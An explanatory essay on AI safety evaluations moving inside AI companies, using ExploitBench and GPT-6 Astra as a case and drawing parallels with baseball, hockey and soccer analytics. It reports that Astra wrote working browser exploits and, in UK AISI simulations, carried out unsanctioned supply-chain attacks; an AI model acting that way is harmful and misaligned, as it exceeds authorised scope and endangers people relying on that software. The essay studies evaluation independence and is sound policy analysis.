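# Safety evaluation expertise moving from public research into AI companies

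## What can move inside AI companies, and what outside scrutiny needs

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies that train and release AI models use evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release and what restrictions it needs. Governments, customers and researchers use them to check the companies' claims. Universities, nonprofits and public projects created many of the tests and trained many of the testers. Some of those tests and testers have since moved into the companies, a shift called absorption. The worry is that anyone who cannot rerun a test has to take the company's word for the result.

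OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example of how a task leads to a score and then to a decision. One of the tests was *ExploitBench* (2026), a public benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. The model is given a known security flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has to write an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw in an attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100%. The company was concerned about contamination, the possibility that the model's training data had included these flaws, so its staff built an internal version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it against a hardened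 browser and operating system, where it again produced working attacks.

OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability set by the company's own safety rules. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, added safeguards, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first.

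*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the other main kinds of evaluation. Some are question sets that software grades automatically. Others are "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. In red teaming, experts try to get harmful help out of a model. In uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The automated tests take a few days, but the most thorough evaluations can take several weeks, which matters when a release date is close.

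### Who runs the tests

Developers run most of the tests they report, and they publish the results in a system card, the document released with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists mostly of the company's own tests, though OpenAI worked on one set with Gray Swan, a firm that builds red-teaming tools. Outside evaluators include nonprofits such as METR and Epoch AI, and academic groups such as the Stanford group that built the HELM benchmark suite. Governments also have their own institutes. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for the science of AI evaluation, has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Kenya and Singapore.

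One person can write a test and another can run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, notes that the two jobs can overlap. With ExploitBench, for example, OpenAI first ran a public test and then wrote its own version.

Inside and outside testers can form different impressions of the same model. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Later the same month, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than previous OpenAI models did. The two sets of tests covered different situations, so both results may well be right, but a reader who had only the developer's summary would have missed UK AISI's finding.

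### Methods, data and people

A developer can adopt a published method without taking it away from anyone else, as with Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI released as open source in 2024. Problems arise later if the developer's version and the public version become different. OpenAI's version of ExploitBench includes newer software flaws than the public one, and these are the reason to trust its scores.

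An evaluation method is also not much use without something to run it on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint government exercise in 2025 for which Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no public record of Kenya running the models itself, so its contribution does not establish that it could have repeated the test.

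Data, such as test questions and logs of how people use a system, is different because its owner can withdraw it. The same is true of the computing credits and model access that an evaluator needs. Adan and colleagues treat such resources as fully under an evaluator's control only if the provider cannot take them back at its discretion. They therefore class credits from a provider as partly under the evaluator's control, and a philanthropic grant as fully under it for as long as the grant lasts.

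Some test data is useful only while it stays secret. A held-out set consists of benchmark questions that developers never see, so they cannot train their models on them. This secrecy means that outsiders have to trust whoever holds the questions, and it does not always make scores more informative. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI companies, evaluators and customers. They found that private questions brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. A simulation can only suggest what to look for in the real market.

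A full-time tester can work in only one place, so when she joins an AI developer, outside evaluators lose her judgement about what to try next, though her published papers stay public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teaming results depend on the tester's skill, and that most governments struggle to build and keep this expertise. The developer's own tests may improve when it hires her. But hiring testers, unlike copying their methods, creates a conflict of interest, because a tester who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to go easy on it. The paper recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing, in either direction.

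### Independence and relevance

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their equipment. In practice, this depends on who pays, who selects the evaluator, who grants access and who controls publication. At present, the developer often does all four. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that outside evaluators mostly work at the invitation of a leading developer or are hired by one, and that the developer controls the terms either way.

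Payment is the most familiar problem. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees, or hopes to sell it other services, could lose income by writing a harsh report. Developers' power to choose their evaluators can have the same effect, even when no money is involved. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that it would have government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" test the model. An organisation that wants to be chosen next time may be more cautious about what it writes.

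What an evaluator can find out depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send the model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its activations (the values it computes as it works). Brundage and colleagues reported that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only black-box access. Neither kind of access reveals how a company uses its models internally, and according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, are meant to fill this gap.

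Control over publication is harder to judge, because some secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how a model helps with a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish. In a paper that UK AISI summarised in July 2026, Canada's AI safety institute argued for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding sensitive datasets and details of attacks. The dispute is over who decides what counts as sensitive. Outsiders often can't tell who does, because contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential.

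An evaluator can have some of these freedoms and lack others. A government institute has public funding and publishes under its own name, but it cannot test a model before release unless the developer provides access, which is voluntary in most places. Several US states have begun to write rules for licensed "independent verification organizations", partly to reduce that dependence.

Relevance, a separate matter, is how well an outside test still measures what matters about current systems. In another paper that UK AISI summarised, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to settle first which decision a test should inform. A test can lose relevance through contamination, or because models have become too good for it. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model, because recent models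 scored almost perfectly on them.

If a university group reran the public ExploitBench on Astra with its own money, chose its own methods and published whatever it found, the test would be about as independent as a test can be. But the result would be nearly irrelevant to whether Astra is dangerous. Without special permission, the group would get the ordinary version of Astra, whose safeguards block much of this work, so a low score would reveal little about what the underlying model can do. If the group did get the unrestricted version, it would be repeating a test on which the model has already scored 100%.

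OpenAI's internal version, by contrast, bears directly on the release decision, but OpenAI wrote the test, ran it, scored it and chose what to report. This does not make the result wrong. The finding that Astra was Critical meant delay and extra safeguards for the company, which is a reason to believe it. An outside check would be most valuable for the finding that those safeguards were good enough, because that finding let the release go ahead.

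### Who tests frontier models, and who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards for frontier models (the most capable ones) to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68%, or roughly 353, were internal.

The outside group was small, and the same evaluators appeared in the cards of several developers. Some received funding from developers they help to evaluate. The rest of the money came largely from a few foundations, companies and government bodies, and the researchers found that it was significantly more concentrated than it would be under random allocation. An evaluator that takes no money from developers may therefore still depend on one or two foundations, and a change of priorities at one foundation could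 reduce funding for several evaluators in the same year.

The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, a serious limit that its creators acknowledge. Some organisations are open, such as Epoch AI, which commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data agreements with industry. System cards are less reliable, as Brundage and colleagues found that they sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms or leave them unnamed. Missing names would lead the map to understate the outside share, and undisclosed payments would make the outsiders look more independent than they are. A count also gives a short automated quiz the same weight as weeks of expert red teaming.

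System cards also leave out the studies that researchers carry out independently after a model's release. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) compared developers' reports with outside evaluations and found that outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was limited and declining. But only developers could provide authoritative information on some matters, such as where the training data came from.

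The 68% is a share, so it doesn't show that outside testing has shrunk either. If a developer goes from 10 internal and 10 outside tests to 40 internal and 15 outside tests, the outside share falls from half to about 27%, even though the number of outside tests has risen. Developers have good reasons to test more as their models become more capable, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, presents outside assessments as a complement to internal ones.

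To show a real decline, researchers would need counts for the same developers over several years, with each test's evaluator, type of access and hours of work. They would also need to know which public datasets have closed or gone stale, and which jobs testers moved to. Better reporting would supply part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests, including how the results affect decisions. Data on testers' careers will have to come from another source, because no reporting standard for system cards will track them.

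### Four questions for each case

Professional sport and finance went through absorption before AI did, and the same four questions apply to all three fields.

1. What moved? It may be a method, a dataset, a person or a whole organisation.
2. What stayed public? Old papers and data often survive, but they may describe a world that has changed.
3. Who lost the ability to check? A regulator may keep its access while academics and customers lose theirs.
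4. What restored it? The answer may be a new source of data, a law, a contract or nothing at all.

A copy of ExploitBench's method moved inside OpenAI. The public benchmark, which uses older security flaws, is still available, but outsiders cannot check the scores on the 20 newer ones. OpenAI could let them do so by releasing the 20 tasks, but those tasks would then be open to contamination too, and the next model would need a fresh set.

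## Baseball: analysts hired by teams and tracking data owned by the league

Baseball fans spent decades analysing the game in public before teams began to hire them. The writer Bill James, who began publishing his work in 1977, named the field sabermetrics after the initials of the Society for American Baseball Research. Early sabermetricians mostly had to rely on box scores, which total what each player did in a game but leave out the order of events.

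Volunteers compiled play-by-play records themselves. *One site's mission to unearth baseball history* recounts that in 1983 James started Project Scoresheet, whose members wrote down every play of every game from the 1984 season on. David Smith, a biology professor, founded Retrosheet in 1989 to collect records of earlier games. He got access to the Baltimore Orioles' scorebooks for some 4,700 games, and his collaborators searched old newspapers for accounts of others. Retrosheet now offers free play-by-play records of every major-league game since 1971 and of many earlier ones. Teams supplied many of the scorebooks, but they could not take the data back once the volunteers had copied it.

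### McCracken and the first hires

When a batter hits the ball into the field and reaches base before the fielders can get him out, the official statistics usually record a hit against the pitcher. In January 2001 the website Baseball Prospectus published *Pitching and Defense*, in which Voros McCracken, a student in Chicago, argued that pitchers have little control over whether a ball in play becomes a hit.

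McCracken first separated the results that fielders can't affect, mainly strikeouts, walks and home runs, from the rest. He then calculated what share of the remaining balls became hits:

(hits − home runs) ÷ (batters faced − home runs − walks − strikeouts − batters hit by a pitch)

Dave Burba, for example, faced 848 batters in 2000 and gave up 199 hits, including 19 home runs, along with 91 walks and 180 strikeouts. Not counting any batters he hit with a pitch, he allowed hits on 180 of 558 balls in play, or about 32%. Most pitchers with long careers had rates between 28% and 29%. When McCracken replaced Burba's rates with league averages, his earned run average (roughly, the runs a pitcher allows per nine innings) fell from 4.48 to 4.13.

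Burba might have been easy to hit, so McCracken checked whether pitchers had similar rates from one year to the next, and mostly they didn't. Greg Maddux had one of the best rates in baseball in 1998 and one of the worst in 1999. McCracken also compared pitchers who were alike in other respects but had allowed very different numbers of hits. The following year, the two groups had almost the same rate, .292 and .291. A team that understood this could buy a good pitcher cheaply after an unlucky season.

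Anyone with the public statistics could test the claim, and several people did. Tippett (2003), in *Can pitchers prevent hits on balls in play*, was among the analysts who concluded that McCracken had slightly overstated it, because some pitchers, such as those who throw the slow and erratic knuckleball, do allow fewer hits on balls in play. By then McCracken had left the public debate. The Boston Red Sox had hired him as a consultant about a year and a half after his article, and by early 2003 he had stopped publishing updates to his formulas.

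The Red Sox also hired James. He had consulted for the Kansas City Royals in the 1990s. According to ESPN, the Royals liked the idea of having a sabermetrician but hardly knew what to do with one. That changed as teams built research departments. Cleveland employed eight analysts in 1999 and 55 in 2024, according to Johnson (2025, *Analytics*).

Jack Goin, the Minnesota Twins' research director, described a change across the league similar to Cleveland's. He told CBS Sports in 2017 that probably all 30 teams, or nearly all, had at least one person preparing data for analysis. Only a handful had done so earlier, and the others had paid outside companies to process data they already owned.

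### Mike Fast and catcher framing

When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. The catcher crouches in front of the umpire and can make a strike call on a borderline pitch more likely by receiving it smoothly, a skill known as catcher framing.

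Before the late 2000s, analysts could not measure framing well because they had no precise record of where each pitch had gone. PITCHf/x, a camera system made by Sportvision, provided that record. The league used it in its online game coverage and left the underlying files open. The files contained each pitch's speed, location and movement, with enough detail to reconstruct its whole flight. According to The Hardball Times' *The Lurking Error in Statcast Pitch Data*, public analysts relied on the files for a decade.

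Dan Turkenkopf was one of the first to compare umpires' calls with these locations. He found that changing a close pitch from a ball to a strike saved the catcher's team about 0.13 runs on average, because the extra strike leaves the batter in a weaker position. Mike Fast used this figure in *I Was Framed*, which Baseball Prospectus published in September 2011.

Fast had to separate the catcher's skill from the pitcher's, because some pitchers get generous calls whoever is catching. For each pitcher he counted the extra strikes over five seasons, subtracted the extra balls, and divided by the number of called pitches (those at which the batter did not swing). He made the same calculation for every pairing of pitcher and catcher, and subtracted the pitcher's usual rate. Adding up the differences for each catcher gave the number of strikes he had won or lost. The rest is multiplication, with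 analysts' rule of thumb that ten runs are worth about one win:

100 extra strikes × 0.13 runs = 13 runs

13 runs ÷ 10 runs per win = 1.3 wins

The best catcher, Jose Molina, had saved 73 runs over 18,788 called pitches. That is about 560 extra strikes, or roughly one for every 33 called pitches. Ryan Doumit, the worst, had lost his teams 66 runs. Fast warned that these totals included some luck, but he thought a catcher's framing could add or take away a win or two in a season. That would make framing as important as everything else analysts could then measure about a catcher's defence.

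Fast had good evidence that this was a real skill. When he compared catchers' results from 2008 and 2010 with those from 2009 and 2011, the correlation was about 0.7 (1 would be perfect agreement). Max Marchi, who used a different statistical model that also allowed for the umpire and the type of pitch, got similar ratings, with a correlation of 0.86. Fast's method was weaker for catchers who had spent years with the same pitchers. Joe Mauer, for example, had caught half the pitches in the baseline used to judge him, so the method probably underrated him.

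Readers could also check Fast's arithmetic. He writes that Jonathan Lucroy's 284 extra strikes were worth about 41 runs, but at 0.13 runs each they come to 37, and the table in the same article lists 38. The discrepancy is too small to affect his conclusion.

The Houston Astros announced in January 2012 that they had hired Fast (NBC Sports, *Astros hire Baseball Prospectus analyst Mike Fast*, 2012). He spent seven seasons there and ended as director of research (*Braves name Mike Fast special assistant to the general manager*, 2018). One reader commented under his farewell column, *Spinning Yarn Last Pitch*, that the move was a big loss for the website and a big gain for the Astros.

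But public work on framing continued without him. Baseball Prospectus kept going, whereas several ice hockey statistics sites closed when teams hired the people who ran them. Fast's successor said in *Marking My Debut* that he had already studied framing. A later Baseball Prospectus model used Fast's published corrections for pitch location and improved on his flat value of 0.13 runs per strike by varying the value with the count of balls and strikes.

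Academics also studied framing in *A hierarchical Bayesian model of pitch framing* (2020), and a university course had students estimate framing values in *Lecture 11* in autumn 2025. The league now publishes its own figures on Baseball Savant's *Catcher framing* page, which values each strike at 0.125 runs. At that rate, 100 strikes are worth 12.5 runs, close to Fast's 13. Outsiders did lose access to whatever Fast worked out next.

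### Statcast and the data that only teams receive

Teams knew more than the public about what happens after the batter hits the ball. From 2008 they had data from HITf/x, a system that measured the speed and direction of the ball as it left the bat. The public had nothing similar until April 2015, when fields for the speed, angle, direction and distance of batted balls appeared without warning in the league's open files. Grantland's *Ready, Set, Statcast* (2015) called this the most promising new public data since PITCHf/x.

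The new fields came from Statcast, a system of radar and cameras that the league had just finished installing in all 30 ballparks. Statcast tracks every player as well as the ball, and the league owns it. Bob Bowman, the president of the league's technology company, MLB Advanced Media, had said it would release the data "in unvarnished form" in 2015. In practice, only the batted-ball data came out regularly, as Druschel pointed out in *The early flaws of Statcast data*.

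The league kept the raw records of where fielders and runners moved, and published finished statistics based on them. An early one was route efficiency, a score from 0 to 100% for how directly an outfielder ran to the ball. *MLB's Statcast can break sabermetrics* (Baccellieri, 2017) lists it among the most prominent Statcast measures at the launch. Without the raw records, an outsider could quote a player's score but could not recalculate it or try a better formula.

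Outside analysts still found errors in the data they did have. In 2016 Rob Arthur, a columnist at the news site FiveThirtyEight, discovered that Statcast had trouble with balls on unusual trajectories, which made up more than a tenth of all balls in play. In April 2017, pitchers across the league suddenly seemed to be throwing harder because the league had switched its pitch measurements from PITCHf/x to Statcast without telling anyone, according to CBS Sports' *How Statcast has changed MLB*. Baseball Savant's *Statcast Search CSV Documentation* now explains that the league has adjusted the older speeds to put them on the same scale.

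The system also misses some balls, and the league fills in estimates for them. The Hardball Times' *Accounting for the “No Nulls” Solution* examined this process and argued that the missing data was still a problem. Batters had hit most of the untracked balls poorly, so leaving them out would make hitters look better than they are.

Baseball Savant, the league's website for Statcast data, began as a hobby project by Daren Willman, whom MLB Advanced Media later hired. The site is still free and now offers much more than it did when he ran it alone. The league added bat tracking, including swing speed, in 2024, and the update notes on Baseball Savant (2025) list new data on the distance and height of each ballpark's outfield fences.

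### Whether hiring ended public research

In late 2014 VICE's *How Wall Street Strangled the Life out of Sabermetrics* argued that teams had turned an open science into a secretive trade. In its account, websites such as Baseball Prospectus and FanGraphs had become cheap training grounds for future team employees. The Tampa Bay Rays gave new consultants nondisclosure agreements as soon as they arrived, so that the consultants' findings would stay with the club.

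The essay also quotes Colin Wyers, then director of analytics at Baseball Prospectus, who wrote in 2013 that there was "a brain drain going on". The Astros hired him less than five months later. In his farewell on the site, Wyers expected readers to ask what the continuing loss of people would mean for sabermetrics.

Other sites also lost writers to teams. By December 2015 so many had left Beyond the Box Score that the site published a list of them. Its former managing editor wrote that 10% of him had hated losing some of his best people and 90% was delighted that a major-league club had hired them. Many public analysts wanted a job with a team, and the prospect of one may have encouraged them to publish good work.

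The VICE essay is less convincing when it says that public sabermetrics had produced little new in about five years. It treats Fast's framing study as the last great discovery, but CBS Sports also credits public users of PITCHf/x with findings about injuries and about the strike zone for left-handed batters. Teams hired those discoverers too, but new people kept making discoveries. Public sabermetrics had also never been completely open. Nate Silver kept the formula for his player forecasts secret because, he explained, he was trying to make a living from them.

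Statcast is harder to defend as open science, because a newcomer can replace a departed analyst but not data that the league keeps private. Alan Nathan, a physicist quoted in the University of Illinois' *Baseball Physics* (2017), thought the league might get better statistics sooner if it made everything public, since talented amateurs would work on them for free. Harry Pavlidis, another analyst, had complaints about the system but was amazed at how much the league gave away, calling it "a gift" in a passage reproduced by the fan site Mets360.

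The league replied that it needed time to work out what the new measurements meant. Mike Petriello, a former FanGraphs writer who had joined MLB.com, told CBS Sports in 2017 that access would keep expanding. The league has released a good deal of data since then, so the fear that the public would get only a few statistics for television broadcasts was wrong.

Some outsiders worked with teams but stayed independent. Brian Cartwright, who had a full-time job in mapping, collected statistics from college and foreign leagues and sold them to 15 teams. Jeff Sackmann and Kent Bonham sold college data to 25 teams. All three avoided exclusive contracts, according to CBS Sports, and Cartwright also supplied a public statistics site. But when he took on a special project for one team, he had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Teams sometimes complained to data sellers about offering too much to everyone,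 because this removed the advantage of clubs that had found the information first.

### How far the public is behind

Teams don't publish their best models, so outsiders can't say exactly how far public analysis lags behind. The lag is clearest for data, where the public waited seven years, from 2008 to 2015, for batted-ball records like those the teams had. Any lag in public knowledge of pitch framing must have been short, because outsiders did much of the early work and a team then hired one of them.

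*The Gap Between Public and Private Information*, by Guttridge and Ogren, questioned public analysts' habit of assuming that teams must know vastly more than they do. Guttridge had run research for the Milwaukee Brewers, so he had seen both public and team analysis. The two also had a consultancy that sold analysis to teams, which gave them a reason to think well of outside analysts.

Vince Gennaro, a team consultant and president of the Society for American Baseball Research, thought that even among the teams, the gap in information between the best and worst was large and had grown since the early 2000s. In 2017 he described clubs that simulated how a player they might buy would hit against the pitchers on their schedule, in the ballparks where they would play. A ball hit at 86 miles an hour and a 32-degree angle might be a home run at Yankee Stadium but an easy catch in San Francisco.

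Some of the newer data was private from the start. Motus made a sleeve with a sensor that measured the strain on a pitcher's elbow, and by 2017 it had 27 teams as clients. KinaTrax, which films pitchers' movements at 300 frames a second, processed more than 60,000 pitches in the 2016 season. Each morning the league sent teams a package of data that included players' health details. A public analyst in 2026 can study far more than Fast could in 2011, but may be further behind the teams than Fast was on questions such as which pitcher is about to get hurt.

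### Players' agents

Baseball is a limited guide to AI evaluation because public analysts had no duty to audit the clubs and weren't needed for that. They studied the game because they wanted to understand it, and when they fell behind the teams, most fans missed only some interesting research. A team that misjudges its players still loses games publicly. But an AI developer may not discover that it misjudged its model's safeguards until someone gets hurt, and outsiders may never learn why.

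Agents, who negotiate players' pay, are a closer parallel because they do need to check what the other side says. Public framing statistics helped them. Molina and another catcher, Jeff Mathis, were among the worst hitters in baseball. *How baseball agents are negotiating the gap in information and analytics* (CBS Sports, 2017) suggested that without those statistics both would probably have had to settle for minor-league contracts. Instead, Mathis got $4 million over two years from the Arizona Diamondbacks, and Molina earned more than $7 million from the Rays. Two agency staff confirmed using framing statistics in contract talks.

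Agents had to rely on the public Baseball Savant site for Statcast data, while teams got additional tools from the league. Agents also had fewer people to analyze the data. Octagon, one of the larger agencies, had one baseball analyst, Rod Blunck, who also oversaw its basketball department.

Not every agent minded. Joe Kehoskie, a former agent, thought it unlikely that any agent would discover a statistic that most teams had missed, and he attributed unusually large contracts to teams' needs and a shortage of players. But agents did see a problem in salary arbitration and for marginal players, whose fees to their agents might not cover the cost of special research. In arbitration, a panel hears from the team and the player and decides what the player will earn, usually before he has played long enough to be free to sign with any team.

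The labour agreement in force in 2017 barred both sides from using Statcast data in arbitration. This stopped teams from winning hearings with numbers that agents couldn't check, but it also stopped agents from citing Statcast figures that were already on the public website. The rule did not apply to talks with free agents, who can sign with any team, so a team could still use all its Statcast data when deciding how much to offer them.

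## Ice hockey and soccer: public statistics sites that closed or lost their data

When National Hockey League (NHL) teams began to hire public analysts, fans often lost the analysts' websites as well as their writing. One or two people had usually built and run each site in their spare time, and they shut it down when they took a team job. FBref, a free soccer site, kept its staff but lost most of its advanced statistics in January 2026, when a supplier withdrew them. The hockey sites proved much easier to replace than FBref's lost data.

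### Extra Skater and War on Ice

Darryl Metcalf launched the hockey site Extra Skater in autumn 2013. At first it averaged one view a day, but according to a Queen's University profile of him, traffic grew to 10,000 a day, and players' agents, hockey writers and NHL clubs began to use it.

The site's main statistics counted every shot a team attempted, including those that missed the net or hit a defender, and compared the total with the opponent's. The statistician Sam Ventura explained to Carnegie Mellon University that teams attempting more shots tend to have the puck longer, so the count helps predict which teams will win in future.

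Extra Skater went offline in August 2014. Reporters soon learned that the Toronto Maple Leafs had hired Metcalf and two bloggers, Cam Charron and Rob Pettapiece, for a new analytics department. The public therefore lost Charron's criticism of the team as well as the site's database. According to CBS Sports' *Maple Leafs create analytics department, hire bloggers*, he had been one of the Leafs' harshest critics in print the season before and had backed up his criticism with numbers.

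The same week, the fan site Russian Machine Never Breaks proposed a replacement in *ExtraSkater is Dead; Let's Build a New Stat Site!* (2014). It planned to put the code online under an open licence so that the project would survive if a team hired the person running it. The site guessed that the work would cost no more than $22,000, even if everyone involved was paid.

Ventura and another statistician, A.C. Thomas, were faster. They had already written programs to collect the NHL's play-by-play data for their research. Thomas told VICE, in *What It Takes to Build an Advanced Hockey Stats Site*, that they had a prototype of their own site, War on Ice, within three days of the news about Extra Skater and opened it to the public about two weeks later. Each of them then spent 15 to 20 hours a week on it for a month.

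War on Ice also lost its founders to teams. The Minnesota Wild hired Thomas and his colleague Alexandra Mandrycky full-time in January 2016, and Star Tribune's *NHL short takes* (2016) mentions that both had consulted for the team since the previous summer. Ventura consulted part-time for the Pittsburgh Penguins for two seasons before becoming their director of hockey research. For months, the people running hockey's best-known public statistics site were also working for teams. There is no sign that this affected the site's numbers, and anyone who doubted them could have recalculated them from the league's data.

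The founders kept the site going until the end of the season. They then took it offline but left its data available for others to use.

### The successors and the league's play-by-play feed

Manny Perry was building a small site called Corsica when he heard that War on Ice would close, so he built a larger database than he had planned. He launched the site in late February 2016. He hoped to keep some of War on Ice's features available, though he did not see Corsica as a replacement. He told VICE that the charts were fairly easy to make and that designing and filling the database took the longest.

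More sites closed in summer 2017, including Datarink, whose maker, Kevin Kan, joined the Carolina Hurricanes. Canucks Army (2017) reported that many of its writers worried about whether they could keep producing articles, and its parent network partnered with Corsica. Another fan site, Pension Plan Puppets (2017), pointed readers to Natural Stat Trick, which had simple tables and filters.

By the end of 2019, fans could also use Evolving-Hockey. It looked much like Extra Skater, according to Times Colonist's *The top 7 hockey websites of the decade that no longer exist* (2019). Another successor, MoneyPuck, estimates the chance that each unblocked shot will become a goal, a statistic called expected goals. In MoneyPuck's *General Advanced Stats*, a rebound shot from close to the net might be worth 0.5 expected goals, and a long shot by a team with a player in the penalty box 0.01. MoneyPuck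 offers free downloads for every season from 2008–09 to 2025–26.

Most public hockey statistics start from the same play-by-play feed, as Pension Plan Puppets' *First impression of NHL Edge* explains. During each game, people at the rink record every event, and one of them taps the location of each shot on a diagram of the ice. The free program Hockey-Scraper can collect these records for seasons back to 2007–08. Anyone who wanted to replace Extra Skater could therefore rebuild its statistics, including those for past seasons, without Metcalf's help.

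The feed also let outsiders check the league's published statistics. Travis Yost, a hockey writer at the Canadian sports network TSN, complained in 2016 that many figures on the NHL's official statistics pages were wrong, and that the league had not fixed them a year after analysts pointed them out. Reporters who wanted reliable numbers used War on Ice.

But the analysts could not check the feed itself so easily. A change of equipment once introduced a systematic error into the recorded shot locations, and every site that used them would have inherited it. The feed also doesn't show for certain whether a shot was a rebound, so people who build expected-goals models assume it was if it came soon after another shot from nearby. Nor can volunteers work out from a list of events where every player was on the ice. The public depends on what the league releases of that data from its newer tracking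 system, NHL Edge, much as baseball fans do with Statcast.

The successors could exist because the NHL tolerated them, but it had not promised to keep the feed open. Shortly before the news about Metcalf, the league had added a ban on unauthorised scraping (automatic copying by software) to its website's terms. It said it did not mean the ban for statistics sites, and Extra Skater seems to have closed only because of Metcalf's new job. The feed still has no official documentation, according to Data Driven Hockey's *Hockey Modelling Resources*, so users have written their own.

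Some of the analysts also returned to public writing. Tyler Dellow took down his hockey blog when the Edmonton Oilers hired him. After the team let him go in 2016, he wrote for the sports site The Athletic until the New Jersey Devils hired him in 2019. Metcalf stayed in Toronto and rose to assistant general manager. The team parted ways with him in July 2026, about twelve years after he closed his site, according to The Leafs Nation's *Maple Leafs part ways with AGM Darryl Metcalf* (2026).

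### FBref and Opta

Sports Reference, which runs free statistics sites for several sports, launched FBref in 2018. The site became popular for advanced statistics such as expected goals, which work in soccer much as they do in hockey. For example, FBref's *Football Matches on Sunday January 26, 2025* (2025) lists Manchester United's 1–0 win at Fulham. United won even though its chances were worth only 0.3 expected goals, compared with 0.7 for Fulham's.

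Nobody could calculate these figures from a public feed like the NHL's. Commercial companies employ people to record the details of each match, and they sell the data. FBref's first supplier of advanced data was StatsBomb. In October 2022 Sports Reference announced that it had switched to Opta, a brand of the data company Stats Perform, in its largest data deal to date. The switch added ten women's competitions. By 2024 FBref had advanced data for more than twenty competitions, and its pages carried the promise "We will never in the future have less data than we do today."

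On January 20, 2026, Sports Reference announced that it had removed the advanced statistics from FBref, its soccer site. Its supplier, Stats Perform, had sent a letter ending its access to the data and requiring it to immediately delete what it had published. In the letter, Stats Perform accused Sports Reference of violating their agreement. Sports Reference denied this but complied, saying in a statement quoted by Ben Axelrod on the media news site Awful Announcing that a fight to keep the data would have been "costly and uncertain". Stats Perform told The Athletic that it had ended the access because FBref had broken the terms. Neither company explained what the alleged violation was.

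Other explanations are guesses. Axelrod pointed out that eight days earlier FIFA (2026), soccer's world governing body, had chosen Stats Perform to distribute its official data to betting companies. But FBref is not a betting company, and much of the data it lost came from national leagues that FIFA does not run. A newsletter suggested that Opta might have objected to AI companies copying its data from FBref's pages. That would be a more direct reason to act against FBref, but no public evidence supports it.

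FBref's *League Summary* for the 2025–26 English Premier League still includes shots, saves, fouls, crosses, interceptions and tackles won. The women's sports site The IX Sports had written that little was left on FBref apart from scores and leading scorers, which was too pessimistic, at least by the end of the season. Manchester City and Liverpool took almost the same number of shots, 595 and 588, but City's players scored 74 goals and Liverpool's 61. Readers can no longer use expected goals on FBref to help judge whether City had better chances or was better at finishing them.

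Women's soccer lost the most. The IX Sports checked seven competing sites for ten women's and ten men's competitions. On average, 19% of the sites had expected goals for a given women's competition, compared with about two-thirds for a men's competition. Opta's public site covered two of the women's competitions, although the company collects data on hundreds of women's and men's leagues. The data still exists, and a site that can pay for it may be able to publish it again.

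Some of FBref's users found another way to get Opta's data. Two weeks after the cut, Hudson River Blue, a site about New York City FC, announced that the statistics app Sofascore would supply it with analysis and graphics. Sofascore also gets its data from Opta, as Strand notes in *Hudson River Blue partners with Sofascore*. Hudson River Blue could again publish detailed statistics, but it still depended on Opta.

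StatsBomb, FBref's earlier supplier, also publishes free files that list each pass and shot in selected competitions, including the 2022 men's World Cup and the 2023 Women's World Cup. Researchers who have downloaded them can keep testing their own expected-goals models even if StatsBomb stops adding to the collection. But StatsBomb chooses the competitions, and the files can't be used to analyse last weekend's matches.

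### When a lost site or data source can be replaced

Extra Skater's users had a substitute within weeks, although the only person who ran the site had left. FBref lost a data licence but still had its whole staff, who had spent thousands of hours on the advanced statistics. At the end of the season, it had no expected goals data for the Premier League. This suggests that outsiders can recover from losing a maintainer if the data is open, but can't make up for a lost licence by working harder, although there are exceptions in both cases.

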